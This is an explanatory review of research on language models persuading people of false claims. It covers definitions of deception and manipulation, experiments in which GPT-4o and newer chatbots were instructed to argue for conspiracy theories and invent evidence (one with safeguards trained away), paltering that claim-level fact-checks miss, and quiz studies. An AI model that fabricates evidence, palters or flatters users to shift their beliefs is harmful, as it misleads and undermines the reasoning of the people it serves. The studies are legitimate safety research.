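# Language models that persuade people of falsehoods, and the ethics of studying them

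## What counts as deception by a language model

Large language models are programs that generate text by predicting, a fragment at a time, how a passage is likely to continue. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on models that have been trained further for conversation. These chatbots can change people's minds, including in favour of false claims. Researchers study this through conversations between volunteers and chatbots, experiments on model training, automated tests, and records of ordinary chatbot use. The work with volunteers raises an ethical problem, because a successful experiment on false persuasion leaves someone believing something false, at least for a while.

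In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked American adults to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discuss it with a chatbot. One participant chose the theory that the government controls behaviour with "chemtrails", chemicals supposedly released from aircraft, and rated it 49 on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers had instructed the chatbot, which ran on a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, to make the most compelling case it could for the theory, to argue as a confident expert, and to invent evidence if that helped. The participant could not see these instructions. The chatbot endorsed the theory at once, citing "classified documents" and independent laboratories that had supposedly found barium, aluminium and strontium in the air. It then claimed that chemtrails damaged health and ecosystems,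 and agreed with the participant's growing outrage. By the end, the participant was writing that "we need to stand up to people in power", and raised the rating to 99.

A transcript like this shows that the chatbot said false things and that someone believed them, but not what kind of failure, or success, took place. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot that tells a user a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. The model could make the same statement because it lacks good information and produced something plausible, because it had access to mixed evidence but its training rewarded agreement with users, or because it has an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that the user's false belief serves.

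The mildest reading of a false answer is honest error. *Confidently Deceptive*, a 2026 study with written rules for labelling model answers, excludes cases where it finds only a miscalculation, a misread option or an unsupported inference. A speaker may instead be indifferent to truth and say whatever serves their purpose, true or not. The chemtrail instructions fit that description well, because Costello and colleagues gave other participants a chatbot with the same instructions and the target reversed. The side the chatbot took therefore depended on the assignment, not on any facts about aircraft.

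Lying is narrower than deception. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, a lie requires a statement that the speaker believes to be false, so leaving something out is not enough. Paltering means misleading someone with true statements. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, gives the example of a politician who says that "some people" may have to pay higher taxes under a plan that raises everyone's. Language models can palter too, but tests tend to miss it. Shi and colleagues surveyed 50 benchmarks and found that all of them tested for fabricated content, but only three touched on true statements with a misleading slant.

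Persuasion is any attempt to change what someone believes or does by communicating with them. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses or undermines a person's reasoning, and it need not involve a falsehood. *The Ethics of Manipulation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, includes among its tactics guilt trips, peer pressure and gaslighting (making people doubt their own judgement so that they rely on the manipulator's). Siding with the chemtrail participant's outrage may also be manipulation, though sympathy is not always manipulative.

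### Two definitions, and whether they need intent

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, define deception as "the systematic inducement of false beliefs" for the sake of some outcome other than truth. The chemtrail conversation meets this definition fairly easily, since the participant came away with a false belief and the instructions set agreement as the goal. One conversation isn't enough to show that the inducement was systematic, because a single bad answer could be a coincidence. Park and colleagues mean a regular pattern that makes sense given what the system's training or use promotes. The same instructions produced that pattern among Costello and colleagues' other participants, moving them towards their theories on average.

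Park and colleagues say that their definition does not require an AI system to literally have beliefs or goals. Tarsney is less sure, because saying that a system causes false beliefs as a way of promoting an outcome arguably does attribute an intention to it, even if Park and colleagues mean the phrase loosely. This matters little for the chemtrail chatbot, since people supplied the intention. It matters more for a chatbot that flatters users because flattery earned good ratings in training, which Park and colleagues count as deception. They also count a model that repeats a popular misconception about knuckle-cracking and arthritis because it learned to imitate human writing, though that case is very hard to distinguish from honest error.

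Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, objects that the definition is useful for sorting risks but too coarse to explain why a model produced a given answer. Shkolnikov imagines a machine that tosses two coins, one to decide whether it announces an illegal trade and the other to decide whether it promises to admit the trade. A quarter of the time it announces a trade and a cover-up, but nothing in the machine selects the cover-up for its effect on anyone. Park and colleagues could probably exclude this machine, because its falsehoods promote no outcome. Shkolnikov's other case, in which a person reads out a misleading script that somebody else wrote, is harder to exclude. The listener ends up with a false belief, but the strategy came from the writer. GPT-4o's role in the chemtrail conversation was similar to that of the person reading the script, except that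 GPT-4o composed the details itself.

The second definition comes from El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. They divide persuasion into rational persuasion, which works through relevant facts and sound reasons, and manipulation, and they make deception a special case of manipulation, the case that instils false beliefs. A model's output is manipulative, for them, if it meets these conditions:

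- it is likely to shape, reinforce or change someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour;
- it does so by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information;
- it is likely to degrade the autonomy, quality or integrity of the person's decision-making.

A jump from 49 to 99 makes the first condition hard to dispute, and the invented laboratory findings meet the second. One could argue that the third is not met because the participant reasoned well from a false report, since anyone who trusts a report of strontium in the air ought to become more suspicious. El-Sayed and colleagues address this objection by including misrepresentation in their definition, so false evidence can count as an assault on reasoning even when the reasoning is good.

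El-Sayed and colleagues' definition is based on what an output is "likely" to do and doesn't mention intent, although they also quote an older account on which manipulation is intentional and covert. Taken literally, their definition might cover a made-up citation that misleads a user by accident. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from partly the same team, describes deception as *deliberately* causing false beliefs.

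*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts a stricter definition from Ward and co-workers, under which the deceiver must intentionally cause the other party's decision or action, the other party must believe something false, and the deceiver must not believe it. True statements and omissions can meet this definition, as lies can. The last condition is hard to apply to language models. As *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains, a change of context easily alters what a model appears to believe, and models readily take a description of a situation as a cue to play a part. GPT-4o behaved as if chemtrails were real throughout the chemtrail conversation, but we cannot tell from the transcript whether it believed otherwise.

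Tarsney tries to define deception by its effect on the listener, without reference to the speaker's mental states. A statement is deceptive about a question if it tends to move the listener's beliefs further from those she would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, meaning that she has all the relevant information available to humanity and adequate time to think. For a yes-or-no question, let *p* be her starting probability that the claim is true, *q* the probability she would endorse under semi-ideal conditions, and *p′* her probability after hearing the statement. The statement is deceptive if it tends to make |*p′* − *q*| larger than |*p* − *q*|. Suppose the chemtrail participant would settle on 0.05 after a long look at the atmospheric evidence. The conversation then increased the distance from 0.44 to 0.94, which counts as deception regardless of what GPT-4o believed or wanted.

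Tarsney's standard handles paltering well. It also avoids a problem that Jones and Bergen (2024) concede in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*. They define deception in terms of false belief, so somebody has to decide what is false, and people dispute many claims or change their minds about them over time. But Tarsney's standard has considerable drawbacks. It counts an innocent hallucination as deception if it moves the listener the wrong way. And because Tarsney does not assume that the listener deliberates well, a person who would still believe in chemtrails after reading everything could hear fabricated evidence for them without counting as deceived. Tarsney also admits that direct measurement would take thousands of hours of human work for a single model, so few experiments are likely to use the standard as it stands.

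Deception, in the sense most useful for interpreting experiments, is causing someone to hold a false belief in pursuit of a goal other than the truth. This is close to Park and colleagues' definition. The goal may come from a model's training or from whoever wrote its instructions. Honest errors don't count as deception, so the cause of a falsehood matters as well as its effect.

### Harm in the process, harm in the outcome

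El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish process harm from outcome harm. Process harm comes from manipulation itself, which fails to respect a person's capacity to reason, whatever happens next. Outcome harm comes from what the person goes on to believe or do. If the chemtrail participant had finished at 49, with their belief unchanged, they would have suffered only process harm. On this account, rational persuasion involves no process harm but can still turn out badly, as when sound arguments for a healthier diet lead someone into an eating disorder. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act focuses on outcomes, since it bans manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

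Each harm has a matching measure. Propensity is how often a model tries to deceive or manipulate, and efficacy is how far such attempts change what people believe or do. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured both in studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They measured propensity in conversations about public policy, using a second language model to count replies that contained at least one of eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or false promises. These cues appeared in 30.3% of the chatbot's replies when it had explicit instructions to use them, and in 8.8% when it had only a covert goal.

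Often there was no significant difference between the first chatbot and the second in how many people changed their minds. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less belief change, but this may be because the chatbot used fear when a conversation was already going badly. A count of manipulative cues is therefore a poor guide to how many people a model will persuade. Efficacy scores are also limited, because a participant's change of belief may be due as much to the fair arguments in a conversation as to the manipulative ones. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge this by calling their measure "persuasive" efficacy.

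### How a chatbot comes to mislead, and how researchers score it

The quickest way to get a model to argue for a falsehood is to instruct it to. A chatbot's operator can do this through a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the user normally does not see. The chemtrail chatbot was instructed this way. Developers try to block such uses with safeguards, which are training and filters meant to make a model refuse harmful requests. Because a model may refuse, experimenters check compliance, meaning whether it actually argued for its assigned side.

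A developer can also train a model further by rewarding it for persuading people. But a model can mislead even when nobody wants it to. Jones and Bergen note that the text models first learn from contains plenty of persuasive and deceptive writing, and that faulty rewards may teach a model to produce plausible statements instead of true ones. They reserve the term "strategic deception" for a system that can answer truthfully but misleads selectively, when instructions or incentives favour it. Experimenters can vary those instructions and incentives.

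Researchers usually measure the effect by asking participants to rate their belief before and after the conversation and calculating the difference. Costello and colleagues gave participants a one-sentence version of their own theory and a slider on which 0 meant definitely false, 50 uncertain and 100 definitely true. The chemtrail participant's belief thus changed by 50 points. Only people who started strictly between 25 and 75 took part, which left room to move either way but makes the results less informative about firm believers and firm sceptics. Akbulut and colleagues also used a scale from 0 to 100, but they counted the people who crossed the midpoint to the chatbot's side and, separately, those who started on that side or at exactly 50 and moved further in its direction. They compared both counts with those from a group that read one-sided information cards instead of talking to a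 chatbot. Without such a comparison, it is hard to know how much of a shift any one-sided reading on the subject would have produced.

All these ratings come from people, so the studies must follow the rules for research on people. A review board is a committee that approves such research or exempts it from full review. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology's board exempted Costello and colleagues' studies. Informed consent means agreeing to take part after learning what a study involves and what its risks are. Costello and colleagues told participants beforehand that some of the information might be inaccurate, but not which side the chatbot would take. Debriefing means telling participants at the end what was done to them and correcting any false belief it caused. In Costello and colleagues' studies, participants who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory read a written disclosure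 and then talked to a second chatbot, which was meant to rebut the first one's false claims. Akbulut and colleagues debriefed participants with a video, a text and a compulsory quiz.

The central difficulty is that researchers can directly measure a model's efficacy at spreading harmful falsehoods only by misleading people, and the more persuasive the model is, the more people the study misleads. Propensity is easier to measure, since researchers can count manipulative cues in conversations where a second model plays the human, and nobody is misled. Akbulut and colleagues hold that experimenters cannot defensibly cause real harm, citing the Belmont Report, an American statement of research ethics from 1979. They used fictitious supplements and investment funds, with a small bonus payment at stake. Costello and colleagues used theories that their participants already took somewhat seriously,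 and corrected them within the same session. These choices protect participants, but they also make the experiments less informative about what people most want to know. A chatbot's success in promoting an imaginary sleep supplement is weak evidence about whether it could talk a patient out of a real medicine.

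## Experiments in which a chatbot argues for a conspiracy theory

Conspiracy theories are a harder test of false persuasion than imaginary supplements, because most people have already heard something about them and the evidence against them is public. In January 2026, Costello and colleagues reported three experiments with 2,724 American adults, including the one that produced the chemtrail conversation. The July revision of the paper, *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), added a fourth experiment, bringing the total to 3,996 people.

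The researchers wanted to know whether a chatbot allowed to lie would still persuade people better when it argued for the truth. There are decent reasons to expect either answer. People are less gullible than many assume, and strong arguments move them more than weak ones, so the side with the better evidence ought to win. But a person in a conversation sees only what look like facts, and a chatbot that can lie can invent many of these, choosing whichever would be most convincing if true.

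### How the experiments worked

Participants described the theory they were unsure about in a sentence or two, and gave their reasons for half-believing it. A language model screened the answers and rejected any that showed firm belief or firm disbelief, but it accepted unclear cases and loosely related subjects, such as sightings of mythical animals. Participants whose answers were rejected could try once more. They chose theories about subjects including the Kennedy assassination, the September 11 attacks, the origin of Covid-19 and election fraud.

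Each person then talked to a randomly assigned chatbot that argued either for the theory ("bunking" in the paper) or against it. Participants knew they were talking to an AI. They could send up to ten messages and could leave after two. In the first two experiments the chatbot had permission to lie whichever side it took, so they don't compare an honest chatbot with a dishonest one.

The participants were people who were unsure about the theory, and they were randomly assigned to a chatbot, so the side the chatbot took was the only systematic difference between the groups. Comparing how far a chatbot can talk believers out of a theory with how far it can talk sceptics into one would be harder to interpret. Believers and sceptics differ in many psychological respects, so a gap between the two results might come from the people rather than the arguments.

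The researchers used conspiracy theories as a stand-in for false claims in general. Some conspiracies are real, so they ran each participant's theory through an automated fact-check, which rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true.

None of the experiments had a control group that talked about something else. Costello and colleagues left it out because, in earlier experiments of the same kind, people who discussed an unrelated subject with an AI hardly changed their beliefs. This is reasonable, but the comparison between arguing for a theory and arguing against it depends on the assumption that ratings would otherwise have stayed about the same. Suppose that ratings would have fallen by 2 points anyway because people had spent longer thinking about the theory. A measured rise of 13.6 points would then mean a true effect of 15.6, and a measured fall of 12.1 would mean a true effect of 10.1.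 The total difference between the two groups would be unchanged, but the two effects would be clearly unequal instead of nearly equal.

The main evidence that ratings remain stable comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), in which GPT-4 Turbo argued with believers and a control group had an unrelated conversation. The other evidence comes from *Just the facts* (2025), by the same researchers, which tested eight variants of such a conversation on 1,297 people.

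*Science*, which published the 2024 study, has since issued an expression of concern, a formal notice to readers of possible problems. Phelan writes in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error put stray rows into the public dataset. The corrected data, released in September 2026, still show a fall in belief of about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments. The finding looks sound, but it concerns people who already believed their theory. The ratings of people who are unsure may well be less stable.

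Even with a control group of that kind, people might still have moved the slider towards whatever they thought the study expected. After ten minutes of hearing the case for a theory, someone may rate it higher out of politeness, or to look consistent with what they said in the chat.

### GPT-4o with and without its safeguards

The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o that the research organisation FAR.AI had trained further so that it almost never refused a request. The second used the standard model that OpenAI sold to developers, with its usual safeguards. The third used the standard model with an instruction to use only accurate arguments. The table gives the average change in belief (in points out of 100), the share of conversations in which the chatbot complied, and the share of its checked claims that were false.

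| Version of GPT-4o | People | Belief change, arguing for | Belief change, arguing against | Compliance (for / against) | False claims (for / against) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 1,092 | +13.6 | −12.1 | 97% / 98% | 26.5% / 11.8% |
| Standard | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 | 97% / 99% | 22.8% / 4.5% |
| Standard, accurate arguments only | 818 | +4.6 | −11.0 | 85% / 99% | 5.9% / 4.0% |

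In the first experiment, the chatbot was about as good at promoting conspiracy theories as at refuting them. The two effects differed by 1.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 point in favour of the true side to 4 points in favour of the false side. A persuader has a truth advantage if it moves people further when arguing for a true claim than for a false one. The data are consistent with only a small truth advantage, if any, in the first experiment. They are consistent with a somewhat larger one in the second, where the interval extended to 3.6 points in favour of the true side.

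The first effect, a change of 13.6 points, equals 1.19 standard deviations. That would be enormous in most research on persuasion, but it exaggerates the chatbot's effect because the researchers kept only people who were unsure. Their starting ratings were therefore unusually similar, with a standard deviation of about 11 points. Opinions in the general public vary more, so the same change would equal far fewer standard deviations there. The change in points is the better guide: a typical participant moved from slightly above the middle of the scale to near 70.

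Removing the safeguards made almost no difference, because the standard model hardly ever refused. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models refused nearly every direct request for help with a crime, but many complied when asked to persuade somebody else to commit it. Developers seem to have trained their models to withhold dangerous help and paid less attention to one-sided argument, which may explain why the standard model so rarely refused.

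No one knows how long the new beliefs would have lasted, because participants who had heard the case for a theory went straight on to a corrective conversation, which on average brought their belief below its starting level. In the 2024 study, where the chatbot argued against conspiracy theories, the fall in belief was still there two months later. Collecting comparable evidence about arguing for a theory would mean leaving people misled for weeks.

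### Checking the chatbot's claims

The chatbots made 95,707 factual claims in the first three experiments, about 35 per conversation, which is far too many for people to check by hand. Costello and colleagues used other language models instead:

1. GPT-4 read each of the chatbot's messages and split it into separate factual claims, leaving out opinion and rhetoric. A paragraph about the September 11 attacks might yield one claim about the melting point of steel and another about how fast a building fell.
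2. A model from the company Perplexity, which can search the web, looked up each claim. It gave the claim a score from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate), with a short explanation and sources.
3. For the July version, the researchers set aside claims that only gave context or commentary and kept the concrete ones that bore on the participant's theory. This left 12 or 13 per conversation.
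4. They counted a claim as false if it scored below 40.

By this count, the standard GPT-4o told each person about three falsehoods when arguing for a theory.

The method has several weaknesses. The researchers did not plan the analysis in advance, and one language model may make the same mistakes as another. Earlier work found that the Perplexity model agreed well with human fact-checkers, but agreement on familiar topics doesn't guarantee agreement on something like an obscure document that only believers discuss online. A middling score could also mean either that a claim is half true or that the search found little.

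The results also depend on which claims are counted. In the January version, which scored every claim, the chatbot with the accuracy instruction was about as truthful when arguing for theories (an average score of 90) as when arguing against them (91). When the researchers counted only the claims that bore on the theory, the scores were 85.6 and 89.9, a clear difference. Presumably many accurate background claims had offset some inaccurate evidence in the earlier averages.

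### What the accuracy instruction did

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues used the system prompt to instruct GPT-4o to "always use accurate and truthful arguments", even if the events in the theory never happened, and to be as persuasive as it could within that limit. The same rule applied whether it argued for or against the theory. The researchers present this as a proof of concept, not as a defence against determined misuse; anyone who writes the system prompt can leave the instruction out.

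The instruction cut the share of false claims from 22.8% to 5.9% when the chatbot argued for a theory. The standard model got about 4.5% of its claims wrong when it argued against theories, which gives a rough idea of how often it errs when the task does little to encourage falsehoods. Most of the 18-point gap between that rate and 22.8% looks like a response to the instructions to argue for a theory rather than ordinary error, because the model could avoid those falsehoods when told to. Costello and colleagues call its deception "volitional" for this reason. The word is strong for a result that shows only that GPT-4o had enough information about which claims were false to leave most of them out.

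The chatbot reduced belief in a conspiracy theory about as much as before when it argued against the theory. When told to argue for one, it raised belief by an average of 4.6 points, roughly a third of the effect in the first experiment. But that average combines conversations in which the chatbot followed the instruction with conversations in which it did not.

To measure compliance, the researchers used another language model to classify whether the chatbot's first substantive reply tried to persuade the participant of the assigned side. These classifications agreed with those of human raters 84% of the time. By this measure, the chatbot in the third experiment did not comply in 14.8% of the conversations in which it was supposed to argue for a theory. Costello and colleagues read 60 such conversations and found that the chatbot often began by arguing for the theory, then argued against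 it as it introduced accurate facts. These conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points on average.

If *x* is the average change where the chatbot did comply, the overall average is

0.852 × *x* + 0.148 × (−14.4) = 4.55

which gives *x* ≈ 7.8. So a chatbot that stuck to its task and mostly to the facts still raised belief in a conspiracy theory by nearly 8 points. The figure of −14.4 comes from few conversations and is imprecise, but putting either end of its confidence interval into the equation only moves *x* to 6.7 or 9.0.

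This calculation also helps explain why the instruction worked. The average effect fell by about 7.3 points, from 11.9 in the second experiment to 4.6. Around 4 of those points came from weaker persuasion in conversations where the chatbot complied, and the other 3 or so from conversations where it changed sides. The January version of the paper describes the weaker persuasion as a 67% reduction, but the effect in the compliant conversations was 7.8 points, about two-thirds of 11.9, so the percentage is probably the share of the effect that remained.

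Comparing only the compliant conversations could skew the result, because the chatbot probably changed sides most often on theories with the least true evidence in their favour, leaving the more defensible ones in the comparison. The researchers therefore had the model write an opening reply for both sides of every theory, and kept only the theories for which it would have complied either way. Arguing against a theory still moved people 3.2 points further than arguing for it, although the confidence interval (0.2 to 6.1) nearly reached zero. With the accuracy instruction in place, there was a truth advantage, but probably a modest one once refusals are excluded.

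The experiment can't establish that lies accounted for most of the original effect. The falsehoods and the belief change shrank together, but the instruction may also have changed other things, such as how confident the chatbot sounded or how often it mentioned the other side. The first two experiments also provide some evidence against that explanation. When the chatbot argued *against* theories, the version without safeguards made false claims more than twice as often as the standard model but was no more persuasive.

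### Misleading people with true statements

A chatbot that mostly avoids falsehoods can still raise belief in a false theory by paltering, or misleading people with true statements. It might tell someone worried about chemtrails that governments have released substances from aircraft to make rain, and that American agencies once experimented on citizens without their consent. Both statements are true, but neither is evidence that the trails behind airliners contain anything unusual. Costello and colleagues think GPT-4o did this in the third experiment, picking out suggestive facts and leaving out the context that would make them look ordinary.

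They present evidence that persuasion did not depend on a high rate of falsehood. In the January version, arguing for a theory still raised belief in the quarter of conversations where the chatbot's claims scored highest for accuracy, by 13.4 points in the first experiment, 9.7 in the second and 8.2 in the third. The third figure is close to the average for all compliant conversations under the accuracy instruction, so the most accurate conversations seem to have been about as persuasive as the rest.

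This is fairly good evidence that true statements helped mislead people, but it is indirect. Accuracy was not randomly assigned. It varied with the subject, and a theory with more real evidence behind it would allow a conversation to be both more truthful and more persuasive. A little under one falsehood per conversation also remained, and a single invented fact might account for much of the persuasion. Most importantly, the fact-checking scored claims one at a time, so it could not detect a misleading impression created by accurate claims. A more direct test would ask informed readers to judge the impression left by each conversation as a whole.

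The same limitation makes such conversations hard to catch in ordinary use. A fact-checker or an automated monitor that looks for false statements will find little to flag in a paltering chatbot's claims. Most of these conversations would probably still count as deceptive by Tarsney's standard, which compares a listener's belief with what she would think after seeing all the evidence.

### Newer models, and one that refused

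GPT-4o was not a new model by 2026, and its behaviour may not be typical of other models. The fourth experiment, with 1,272 people, therefore tested Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic, Gemini 3 Pro from Google, Grok 4 from xAI and GPT-5.2 from OpenAI. All four had their standard safeguards, and the instructions again allowed them to lie. Costello and colleagues found no consistent truth advantage across the models they tested, which could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, so the near-equality in the first two experiments was not just specific to GPT-4o.

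Unlike the other models, GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote conspiracy theories. This is the best evidence in the series that a developer can block such uses through the model itself, without relying on whoever writes the system prompt. Such consistent refusals also seem to be recent. Kowal and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the conspiracy experiments, had tested slightly older models on requests to argue for conspiracy theories or for undermining human control of AI. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused between 15% and 20% of the time, while earlier models had hardly refused at all. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every persuasion request in the test, including ones on far more harmful subjects. The tests differ in their details, but the change from GPT-5.1's occasional refusals to GPT-5.2's nearly constant ones is large for one model generation.

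A model's refusals reveal little about how persuasive it would be if it complied. A model that argued for the theory in only 5% of conversations, raised belief by 12 points when it did, and otherwise left belief unchanged would have an average effect of 0.6 points. It would look harmless, although its arguments would be as strong as GPT-4o's. The average is useful for estimating what happens when people misuse the model as sold, but not for judging the risk from a version whose safeguards someone has trained away, as FAR.AI did with GPT-4o's.

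The prompts may also have affected compliance. In the first experiments, they described the conversation as part of a research study on persuasion, and a model might comply more readily with a researcher than with a propagandist. Kowal and colleagues report that small changes in wording had little effect on compliance in their tests, which makes this less of a concern.

### Large shifts, and who moved

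In the first experiment, the average shifts were similar in both directions, but large shifts were more common among people who heard the case against their theory. Of these, 16% moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Arguments for a theory more often produced small shifts. Costello and colleagues interpret this to mean that the chatbot persuaded many people that their theory might have some truth to it, whereas its arguments against theories led a smaller number to give them up almost entirely. The chemtrail participant, who went up by 50 points, was therefore unusual.

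Part of this difference may come from the scale, because a rating above 60 can't rise by 40 points and a rating below 40 can't fall by that much. If starting ratings were roughly bell-shaped around their average of 55, with the standard deviation of 11 points mentioned earlier, about a third of participants could not have risen by 40 points, and only about a tenth could not have fallen by 40. Leaving those people out would change the comparison from 16% against 7% to something like 18% against 10%, so the limits of the scale probably don't explain the whole difference. The researchers looked for this pattern only after seeing the data, and they treat a truth advantage in large or lasting changes of mind as a possibility for further research.

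The researchers also looked for traits that made people easier to persuade. Before the conversation, participants answered 15 questions about their general tendency to believe in conspiracies. In each of the first three experiments, arguments against a theory worked less well, relative to arguments for it, on people who scored high. This is discouraging, because a corrective chatbot most needs to reach these people. Prior trust in AI made no consistent difference. Political views mattered in the first experiment, but not in the next two. These analyses were exploratory, and the traits were not randomly assigned, so the results are best treated as leads for further study.

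People who heard a case for one conspiracy theory also became slightly more inclined to believe others that nobody had mentioned, while those who heard a case against one became slightly less inclined to do so.

### What people would post, and what they thought of the chatbot

Participants rated their belief privately on a slider, but Costello and colleagues also had them write mock social media posts. Arguments against a theory had a large positive effect on the posts, while arguments for it had little effect. One plausible explanation is that people are embarrassed to be seen spreading a conspiracy theory. Someone whose belief has risen from 50 to 65 on the slider may still not want their name on the theory. If real posts follow the same pattern, chatbots that promote conspiracy theories will do less damage through sharing than one would expect from the belief ratings. But nobody else was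 going to read these posts, and people who already belong to a group that shares such theories may not feel embarrassed.

People rated the chatbot more favourably when it promoted a theory than when it argued against one. In the first experiment, they rated the quality of its arguments 4.11 out of 5 when it promoted a theory and 3.84 when it argued against one. They also said that it told them more they hadn't heard before when it promoted a theory (6.15 compared with 5.14 out of 10), and they found it more collaborative, but they saw no difference in bias. The second experiment had similar results. According to one sentence in the July version, the pooled ratings were higher for the chatbot that argued against theories. This is probably a mistake, since it contradicts both the separate results and the paper's abstract.

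Participants probably preferred the chatbot that argued for the theory because they had picked theories they found partly credible, so it was agreeing with them, while the chatbot that argued against the theory was telling them they might be wrong. They may also have liked it because any evidence it invented was new to them.

Trust in AI rose in both groups, by 0.52 points on a scale from 1 to 7 after a conversation in favour of a theory and by 0.37 after one against. The difference is small, and in the second experiment it fell just short of statistical significance. Participants gave these ratings before they learned that the chatbot might have misled them, when they had no reason to trust it less.

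## Whether truth persuades better than falsehood when the right answer is known

Costello and colleagues had to use an automated fact-check to decide which of their participants' theories were false. Quiz questions don't need this step because they have an answer key. If a chatbot argues for one of two answers and a participant adopts it, researchers know whether the chatbot helped or misled the participant, and they can measure the harm as a loss of correct answers. Correcting participants afterwards is also easier, because researchers can give them a list of the right answers.

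A known right answer can still go out of date. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) asked which country had the most forest per person. The right answer was Suriname at the time of the experiment, but Guyana has since overtaken it.

A bigger problem is that people often choose the right answer without being persuaded. Suppose 70% of people would get a question right on their own. A persuader with no influence would appear to succeed 70% of the time when arguing for the right answer and 30% of the time when arguing for the wrong one. To tell whether truth persuades better, researchers need to know what people would have answered without any persuasion.

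### A quiz with paid persuaders

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 888 people took an online quiz of ten two-choice questions. A fifth of them took it alone. The rest discussed each question in a chat with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of 354 human persuaders, who were randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer, as was Claude. The study paid quiz takers for correct answers and human persuaders when quiz takers chose the answer they had argued for. Earlier comparisons of humans and AI often gave people little incentive to do well.

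| Quiz takers | Correct answers when the persuader argued for the right answer | Correct answers when the persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| With Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| With a human persuader | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Alone (no persuader) | 70.2% | 70.2% |

Claude persuaded quiz takers more often than the human persuaders did, whether the answer it argued for was right or wrong. When it argued for the right answer, quiz takers went along with it 88.6% of the time, compared with 85.1% for the human persuaders. For wrong answers, the rates were 45.7% and 35.4%.

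Most of the gap between 88.6% and 45.7% exists because people already tended to choose the right answer without persuasion. Compared with people who took the quiz alone, Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 points when it argued for right answers and lowered it by 15.1 points when it argued for wrong ones. This comparison is slightly biased against truthful persuasion, because a group that already gets 70% right has more room to get worse than to get better.

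One way to allow for this is to compare odds. Claude's arguments for the right answer raised the odds of choosing it from about 2.4 to 4.7, and its arguments for the wrong answer raised the odds of choosing that answer from about 0.42 to 0.81. Both nearly doubled the odds. This rough calculation from group averages suggests that Claude was about equally persuasive on either side.

Liu and colleagues then tested DeepSeek v3 on a partly different set of questions. It raised accuracy by 8.3 points when arguing for right answers and lowered it by 17.5 when arguing for wrong ones. This second study had no human persuaders, so the researchers compared DeepSeek with those from the first study on the types of question that both studies used. DeepSeek was significantly more persuasive than the humans only when arguing for wrong answers.

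Confident wording may have helped the models persuade people. Claude wrote about 70 words per question, against 14 for the human persuaders, and used more words such as "completely" and "definitely". People who read more of these words tended to comply more often, which statistically accounted for part of Claude's lead. But DeepSeek used such words even more often than Claude and was less persuasive overall, so these words can't be the whole explanation.

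### Confident people and unsure people

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) largely removed the head start by writing questions that people find very hard. One was whether a billiard ball would be smoother than the Earth shrunk to the same size. Participants answered 30 such questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and got about half right, no better than guessing. They also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100%.

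Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, spending up to five minutes on each. In the first three experiments, the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which was told to argue for an assigned answer and allowed to lie. On the fifth question, it always argued against the participant's original answer.

In the first two experiments, with 123 and 128 students, the fifth question was the one each participant felt least sure about. GPT-4.5 was very persuasive on these questions, and whether it was right made no detectable difference. In the first experiment, it persuaded people 76% of the time when it was right and 82% when it was wrong, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

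In the opening conversations, by contrast, when GPT-4.5 disagreed with participants, it persuaded them 84% of the time if it was right and 57% if it was wrong. These conversations covered questions on which participants were very confident, and took place before they could judge the adviser's record.

Jones and colleagues later pooled 677 conversations from all four experiments in which a model and a participant disagreed and the adviser's record could not explain the result. The models succeeded 81% of the time with true answers and 71% with false ones. In the fitted model, this advantage grew from about 1 percentage point for people who were 50% confident to about 17 points for people who were 90% confident. Most of the increase came from people who were right. As their confidence rose from 50% to 90%, the predicted success of a false argument fell from 82% to 60%. Over the same range,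 the predicted success of a true argument with people who were wrong fell only from 83% to 77%.

This protects people less than it might seem. Participants were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their initial answers, and 45% of those answers were wrong. People are also more likely to consult a chatbot about things they are unsure of.

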